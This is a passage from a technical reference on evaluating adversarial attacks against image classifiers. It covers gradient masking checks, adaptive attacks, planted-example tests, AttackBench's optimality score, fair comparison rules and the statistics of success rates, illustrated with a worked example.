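On the WideResNet, the two APGD attacks took 556 seconds and all four attacks took 2,449, so FAB and Square used more than three quarters of the time without adding any successes. Melis and colleagues suggest running only the APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and the full set when gradient masking is suspected. But an evaluator may not know whether a new defence masks its gradients, so it is safer to drop FAB and Square only after other checks have found no sign of masking.

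Even ordinary adversarial training needs to be checked for gradient masking. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) cites a 2025 study that found it in TRADES under certain training settings, including some batch sizes and learning rates.

Some defences are also designed to mislead attacks that use only scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a new random factor for every query. The label stays the same, but the confidences vary, so an attack like Square can count a random shift as progress. An attacker who sees at least three confidences with enough precision could in principle cancel the factor by calculating the DLR loss from their logarithms. Differences between these logarithms are proportional to differences between the logits.

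### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack is the same for every defence, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. An adaptive attack starts from the particular defence and asks which part of it is stopping ordinary attacks. There are standard techniques for several common obstacles:

- If a component has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real component forwards but substitute a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For a purifier that changes the image only slightly, the substitute can simply return its input. This technique is called BPDA.
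- If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. For one randomised defence, they found a robust accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the 52.8% its developers had reported.
- If the defence has a detector, the attacker can try to match the internal features of a clean image from another class.

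Choosing and combining these techniques takes judgement. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had optimised a loss that didn't closely match attack success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed an input that the classifier would mislabel.

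The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only existing techniques. Tramèr and colleagues generally ran plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, attacked the whole defence at once if they could, and added complexity only when this failed. They also found that combining adversarial training with several of the defences gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak.

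They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that they broke all thirteen isn't an estimate of how many published defences would fail. Not every defence dropped to 0% accuracy, either. But the review is strong evidence that a paper can report an "adaptive attack" and still have an unsound evaluation. Evaluations of purifiers have had similar problems since then. Talluri describes a 2025 study in which the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed once the attackers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

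### Planting an adversarial example

Breaking a defence proves that its evaluation was too weak, but finding a better attack can take a lot of work. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct test of the attack. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the evaluator:

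1. draws random points close to the image and others at the very edge of the perturbation budget;
2. runs them through every layer of the network except the last to get their features;
3. trains a new last layer with two classes, which must put the original image and the nearby points in one class and the edge points in the other without a single mistake;
4. runs the original attack on the altered network, starting from the clean image.

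Every edge point is then an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. The evaluator also rescales the new logits to match the range of the old ones, because the test might otherwise remove the very large logits that made the attack fail.

The test can be too easy, so the evaluator also tries random points within the perturbation budget, using about as many points as the attack uses queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack works. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds almost every adversarial example. If the attack can't do this on any version, it has failed the test.

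The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen defences failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The original evaluation of one of these two scored 0.04. Its code had allowed some of the network's internal statistics to change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to about 1%.

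The other newly broken defence used a detector, so the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the evaluator plants only examples that the detector accepts. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but shouldn't pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted the classifier and detector together scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

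Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation, since two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack pushed images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the altered network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the stronger attacks that broke defences also failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks on those defences may exist.

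### Following the attack step by step

An evaluator can also record the step at which each image is first misclassified. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested small networks on greyscale pictures of clothing and found that this measure separated the networks more clearly than the average loss did. An undefended network usually misclassified an image at the first of 20 PGD steps, while the network trained at a budget of 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20.

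The direction of the gradient was harder to interpret. At the start of the attack, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Yet the second network was far more robust at a budget of 0.2, with an accuracy of 68.2% compared with 8.4% for the first. Sharp changes in gradient direction can be a sign of masking, but they don't prove it.

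The study's evidence that similar losses can hide large differences in robustness is weaker than it looks. The similar losses come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The large difference in accuracy appears only at a budget of 0.2. The study covers one small architecture and one set of images, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to plot accuracy against the number of steps.

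### Checks to run, in order

The early checks are quick, and the later ones take more work. Each is paired with a symptom that should make the evaluator distrust a low success rate.

1. Inspect the true label's confidence on clean images and count the zeros in the gradient. If many confidences round to 1 and many gradient entries are exactly zero, the logits are probably too large for cross-entropy. Calibrate the temperature or switch to DLR and see whether the success rate rises.

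2. Compare the computed gradient with a direct measurement. Move the image a small distance η forwards and backwards along a random direction v, and calculate (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η. A large disagreement with the computed slope means that the gradient is wrong or that the loss is too jagged for it to help. *DRIFT* (2025) used this check on its own ImageNet defence and reported mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01, with a median gradient length of 1.67. The mismatch needs to be small relative to the slope. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, a gradient of that length has a typical slope of only 0.004 along a random direction, so an absolute error of 0.01 would be larger than the slope itself.

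3. Double the number of steps, then double it again. If more steps still raise the success rate, the attack hasn't finished. A flat curve is reassuring only if other step sizes give the same result, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off too early.

4. Increase the budget until the attacker can replace the image completely. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image plain grey, and a budget of 1 allows any image at all. If a larger budget does not reach 100% success, the attack is failing. The same is true if success falls as the budget grows. On one ballot classifier in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. With the margin loss, it was 0% at both budgets.

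5. Try adversarial examples made on other networks, and run Square Attack. A white-box attacker has more information than either method needs, so transfer attacks or Square should not beat the white-box attack. Compare the results image by image, because the white-box attack can have the higher overall success rate and still miss examples that the others find.

6. Replace the gradient with random noise and keep everything else the same. If random noise beats the gradients, or does about as well, the gradients contain little useful information. *Keep It Real* found this for a purifier based on image compression and attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking.

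7. Run the guaranteed-example test with the final attack and settings. A score below 0.95 means that the attack misses adversarial examples known to exist, so its low success rate on the real classifier is not good evidence of robustness.

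## Comparing attacks on equal terms

Even after confirming that two attacks work properly, an evaluator can compare them unfairly, for example by giving one far more computation. Evaluators usually measure computation in passes through the network. One step of PGD takes a forward pass, which computes the logits for an image, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. In Zhang and Wu's tests on the undefended ResNet-50, ten steps of PGD took about 20 passes per image, while the longer setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack took about 18,000.

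A fair comparison holds seven things equal:

| What to hold equal | How |
|---|---|
| Model | Use the same trained copy, with the same detector or purifier in front of it |
| Images | Attack the same correctly classified images and save the list |
| Targets | Give every targeted attack the same target class for each image |
| Norm and budget | Measure every change in the same norm and apply the same limit |
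| Computation | Set one limit on forward and backward passes per image, including restarts and internal searches |
| Tuning | Try the same number of settings for each attack, on images outside the test set |
| Implementation | Name the library and version, and check each attack against a second implementation |

It is best to limit the number of backward passes each attack can use and to report its running time as well. Limiting only the number of steps is not enough, because some attacks restart several times or search for a constant, and some need more than one backward pass per step. Running time should be reported because some work, such as solving QuadAttacK's quadratic programs, adds time but no passes.

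### How AttackBench works

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe a benchmark that enforces most of these rules, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. A wrapper around the network counts the forward and backward passes that an attack makes for each image.
2. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. After that, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can run on without crashing but makes no further progress.
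3. The wrapper saves the smallest successful change found at any point, because some implementations return only the last image they tried.
4. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Together, these changes stand in for the unknown best possible attack.
5. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to this combined result, then averages the scores over several models.

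Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the size of the change, so the benchmark adds a search for the smallest budget that works. It runs each attack ten times at different budgets, starting at 1/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one budget that works and one that fails, then searches between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets only about 100 steps.

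Every attack uses its default settings except Carlini and Wagner's, which Cinà and colleagues shortened because its usual 10,000 steps would exceed the limit.

### The optimality score

The score compares areas under the curve of accuracy against budget. Let a be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attack fools the model on every image. With both areas measured from a budget of 0 to ε₀:

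optimality = (a × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a × ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

An attack that matches the smallest known change on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

For the ten images from the section on success, attack A needed changes of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 12, 14, 15 and 16, and attack B needed 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, all in units of 1/255. Assuming both lists are in the same image order, the smaller change for each image is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so ε₀ is 8. Because the areas stop at ε₀, any larger change counts as 8. The areas are 4.4 for A, 5.5 for B and 4.0 for the combined attack, which gives A a score of 3.6/4, or 0.90, and B a score of 2.5/4, or 0.63. B is better by mean change, but A is better by this score because its four largest changes each count as only 8.

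Adding one image on which both attacks do equally well can reverse this order. If both need a change of 20 on an eleventh image, ε₀ rises to 20 and A's bad results count in full. A's score falls to 0.82 and B's rises to 0.91.

AttackBench uses thousands of images, but the hardest image alone still determines ε₀. For its CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained with extra data, the plotted L-infinity curves run to about 0.25, eight times the usual budget of 8/255. An evaluator who cares only about small changes can use the same formula but measure the areas only up to that budget.

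### Which attacks ranked highest

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, seven of them defended. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. They report 815 experiments, but the counts they list for each norm and dataset add up to 650.

These are the three highest average scores for each norm that this reference covers, printed as percentages. DDN, FMN and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks.

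| Images and norm | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | APGD, targeted: 97.6 | APGD: 97.5 | Iterative FGSM: 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | DDN: 92.9 | APGD: 92.9 | APGD, targeted: 92.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | APGD, targeted: 99.2 | PDPGD: 98.2 | FMN: 98.2 |
| ImageNet, L2 | DDN: 98.6 | APGD, targeted: 98.1 | Iterative FGSM: 97.3 |

"Targeted" here means the attack tries several target classes, but any wrong label counts as a success. APGD did well at finding small changes even though its designers built it for a fixed budget. No version of Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the top five under either norm, but that result applies only to the shortened attack.

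The averages hide large differences between models. Under L-infinity, one implementation of FAB scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four of the five CIFAR-10 models. On the fifth, which uses the k-winners-take-all defence, it eventually fooled the model on 99.9% of images, but with changes so large that it scored 0.6. This lowered its average to about 78, compared with 93.2 for the best PGD implementation. FAB would still be a good choice for an ordinary adversarially trained model.

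Running times also depend on the library that implements the attack. On CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282, although they used almost the same number of passes. When the libraries processed images one at a time, the attacks took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds, so most of the original gap came from how the two libraries process images in batches.

### Different code for the same attack

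The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The largest gaps between libraries that Cinà and colleagues describe are all for the APGD attack. AdvLib and ART are two of these libraries. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9 (original code) | 26 (ART) | ART makes five random starts instead of one |
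| ImageNet, L2 | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original code) | AdvLib uses DLR, the original uses cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 97.0 (AdvLib) | 39.1 (original code) | AdvLib uses DLR, the original uses cross-entropy |

The five random starts, which normally help, used up the passes here before the search could try smaller budgets. The original code did best in one test and badly in the other two, so the original authors' version is not always a safe choice.

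The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap on ImageNet, since cross-entropy and the logit margin, on which DLR is based, gave similar averages in Xie and colleagues' ImageNet tests. An evaluator could check this by running both libraries with the same loss.

Some implementations crashed. For example, the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and another attack's original code crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image.

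### What the optimality score leaves out

The score depends only on the size of the changes, not on label confidence or the true label's rank. An attack that makes the classifier highly confident in its mistake scores no better for that confidence, and scores worse if achieving it requires a larger change.

AttackBench counts a wrong label as a success even if the classifier would have rejected the image as too uncertain. This affects its results for Stutz and colleagues' CCAT network, a CIFAR-10 model meant to be used with a confidence threshold. The best attacks made CCAT mislabel every image with L-infinity changes of only about 0.004, but that count includes any images the threshold would have rejected.

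The benchmark also counts only untargeted success. Cinà and colleagues ran no significance tests, so a lead of 0.1, such as targeted APGD's over APGD on CIFAR-10, is not good evidence that one attack is better.

Some of the low scores look wrong. In the L2 tests, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on each CIFAR-10 model. Its success rates match the share of images each model already misclassified, so it found no adversarial examples. Under the formula it should score 0, but the tables list its scores as between 56.1 and 70.9. The highest-ranked attacks succeeded on almost every image, so a mistake in scoring failures would affect them much less.

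### Other ways to rank attacks

#### The best settings at every distance

In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why studies with correct results can reach opposite conclusions about the same two attacks. They found that some attacks' curves crossed, as in the ten-image example, and that some attacks' best settings changed with the size of the perturbation.

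They divide the range of distances into equal parts, try many settings of each attack and keep the best result in each part. They then draw a curve through each attack's results and compare the areas under the curves. They reason that a real attacker would practise on a copy of the system and learn which settings suit each distance. If security staff were watching, the attacker would use the settings that work best for small changes, and could switch to others when nobody was watching.

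*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* also tunes each attack separately, so that unsuitable defaults don't make a good method look bad. AttackBench keeps each attack's default settings because changing the settings or code could introduce mistakes. Its ranking is useful for choosing a ready-made implementation, while tuned comparisons are better for judging the underlying methods.

Tuning itself makes a comparison unfair if one attack is tried with more settings than another. Suppose that 20 settings of an attack are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and that their results on 1,000 images vary independently. The best of the 20 will look about 3 percentage points better than it is. In practice the gain is smaller, because the settings tend to succeed on the same images. Choosing the settings on different images from those used for the comparison removes the bias.

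#### An envelope over 576 attacks

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) treats known attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts. Each attack combines one of four losses, three ways of weighting the pixels, three norms and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

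Sheatsley and colleagues build the lower envelope of the results, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each budget, and rank each attack by the area between its curve and this envelope. The budget includes computation as well as the size of the change to the input, because some attacks need much more computation than others. DeepFool, for example, needs the gradient of every class's logit. Sheatsley and colleagues complain that most studies leave out this computation.

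An envelope of accuracies can be less demanding than AttackBench's combined result, which takes the best attack for each image. If two attacks fool the model on opposite halves of the images at some budget, the envelope is at 50% accuracy, but the combined result is 0%.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested the attacks on seven datasets, using models with and without adversarial training. The ranking changed with the type of data, the model's robustness and the attacker's assumed limits. The benefit of each attack component also depended on the other components used with it. They therefore recommend judging attacks only for a stated setting.

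#### What an attack adds to an ensemble

*Adversarial Frontiers* objects that AttackBench scores each attack alone, although a mediocre attack may succeed where the best one fails. It also objects that AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes, although some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200.

The alternative is to divide one total budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among several minimum-norm attacks. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack raises the ensemble's optimality most per added pass, so an attack is valued for what it adds to the others. Under L-infinity, the 4,000-pass ensemble uses 800 passes for FMN and the rest for two versions of APGD adapted to search for small changes.

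The study built the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes and an L-infinity norm, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the ensemble did so on only five. AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at those budgets, although it never used more than 6,691 passes per image. Each attack does better on the task it was designed for, which is a fixed budget for AutoAttack and the whole curve for the ensemble.

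The ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks. They could therefore miss adversarial examples on a defence that masks its gradients.

### Judging a defence and judging an attack

Because an attacker needs only one attack to work, evaluators should judge a defence by the worst result on each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 400 of 1,000 correctly classified images, and 250 of those images fool it under both attacks. Either attack alone leaves 60% of the images correctly classified, but together they fool the classifier on 550, so the evaluator should report that 45% remain correctly classified.

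A useful comparison of attacks measures how often each one succeeds with the same amount of computation and how many images it succeeds on that the others miss. Failing on an image that another attack can handle is not a serious fault. In this example, the second attack succeeds on 150 images that the first one missed, even though the two have the same success rate.

*Adversarial Frontiers* uses the worst-case rule to save computation. If a new defence's accuracy curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence, because further passes can only lower its curve. But a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve too, so the reliability of the decision depends on the attacks used to produce both curves.

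### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images is only an estimate of the rate on similar images. With n images and a success rate of p, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

An attack success rate of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The margin falls to 1.9 points at a rate of 90%, and to 1.0 point at 50% with 10,000 images. The formula behind these figures, 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work for rates of 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

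Comparing the separate intervals of two attacks wastes information when both attacked the same images. A paired comparison instead counts the images on which only one attack succeeded. Suppose attack C succeeds on 520 of 1,000 images and attack D on 500. The lead of 2 points could arise in different ways:

| | Successes mostly shared | Successes scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 495 | 400 |
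| Only C succeeds | 25 | 120 |
| Only D succeeds | 5 | 100 |
| Neither succeeds | 475 | 380 |
| C's lead | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.9 to 3.1 | −0.9 to 4.9 |

If b images are fooled only by C and c only by D, the lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is:

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the distance from the lead to either end of the interval. C is clearly better on images of this kind in the first case, but the data are compatible with no difference in the second. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get an interval of −2.4 to 6.4 points in both cases and miss C's clear advantage in the first.

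McNemar's test gives the probability that fair coin flips would split the unshared successes at least as unevenly as observed. This probability is about 0.0003 for a split of 25 to 5 and about 0.2 for a split of 120 to 100.

For medians of distance, rank or confidence, the evaluator can use a bootstrap. Each repetition draws 1,000 images at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two attacks' medians. Each image drawn must keep its results for both attacks. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% interval.

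Counting wins without looking at their size can mislead. Under L-infinity, the ensemble in *Adversarial Frontiers* matched or beat AutoAttack on five models, but four of those results were exact ties and the fifth was a lead of 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 images tested per model. AutoAttack's largest lead was nine images.

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of images. Attacks with random starts can also give different results on each run, so the evaluator should run each of them the same number of times and report the spread. Using thousands of images doesn't make up for testing only one or two models, since the attacks can rank differently on another model.

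### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares two targeted attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. One is a fixed-budget attack with cross-entropy loss, and the other is a minimum-norm attack that only requires the target class's score to tie the highest other score. Both attack the same 1,000 correctly classified images with the same random targets. An attack succeeds if the model predicts the target and the L-infinity change is at most 8/255. Each attack can use up to 2,000 passes per image. The evaluator has already tried ten settings of each attack on 200 other images.

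Both attacks succeed on 190 images, only the fixed-budget attack on 40, only the minimum-norm attack on 20, and neither on 750. The evaluator calculates the medians over the 190 shared successes so that both columns describe the same images.

| Measure | Images counted | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 1,000 | 23.0% (20.4 to 25.6) | 21.0% (18.5 to 23.5) |
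| Median L-infinity change | 190 | 8.0/255 | 6.1/255 |
| Average passes used | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,450 |
| Median true-label rank | 190 | 3 | 2 |
| Median target confidence | 190 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The separate intervals for the success rates overlap, but the paired interval for the fixed-budget attack's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points. The evaluator could draw some conclusions from these results but not others:

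| Sentence | Justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Within these limits, the fixed-budget attack reached more random targets on this model." | Yes | The paired interval excludes zero. |
| "On the shared successes, the minimum-norm attack made smaller changes." | Yes | The median was 6.1/255, compared with 8.0/255. |
| "The fixed-budget attack needs larger changes." | No | It uses the whole budget even when less would do. The evaluator would have to rerun it at smaller budgets. |
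| "On the shared successes, the fixed-budget attack left the model more confident in the target." | Yes | The median confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.44. |
| "Cross-entropy caused the higher confidence." | No | The larger changes could also explain it. A fair test would limit both attacks to the same change on each image. |
| "The fixed-budget attack produces over-confident adversarial examples." | No | The table doesn't give the model's usual confidence on clean images. |
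| "The minimum-norm attack is more efficient." | No | It used fewer passes but also succeeded less often. The evaluator should compare both at 1,450 passes and record the running time. |
| "The model resists these targets on 77% of images." | No | The two attacks together succeeded on 250 images, so the figure is at most 75%, and a better attack could lower it. |
| "The fixed-budget attack is better against adversarially trained models." | No | The evaluator tested only one model. |
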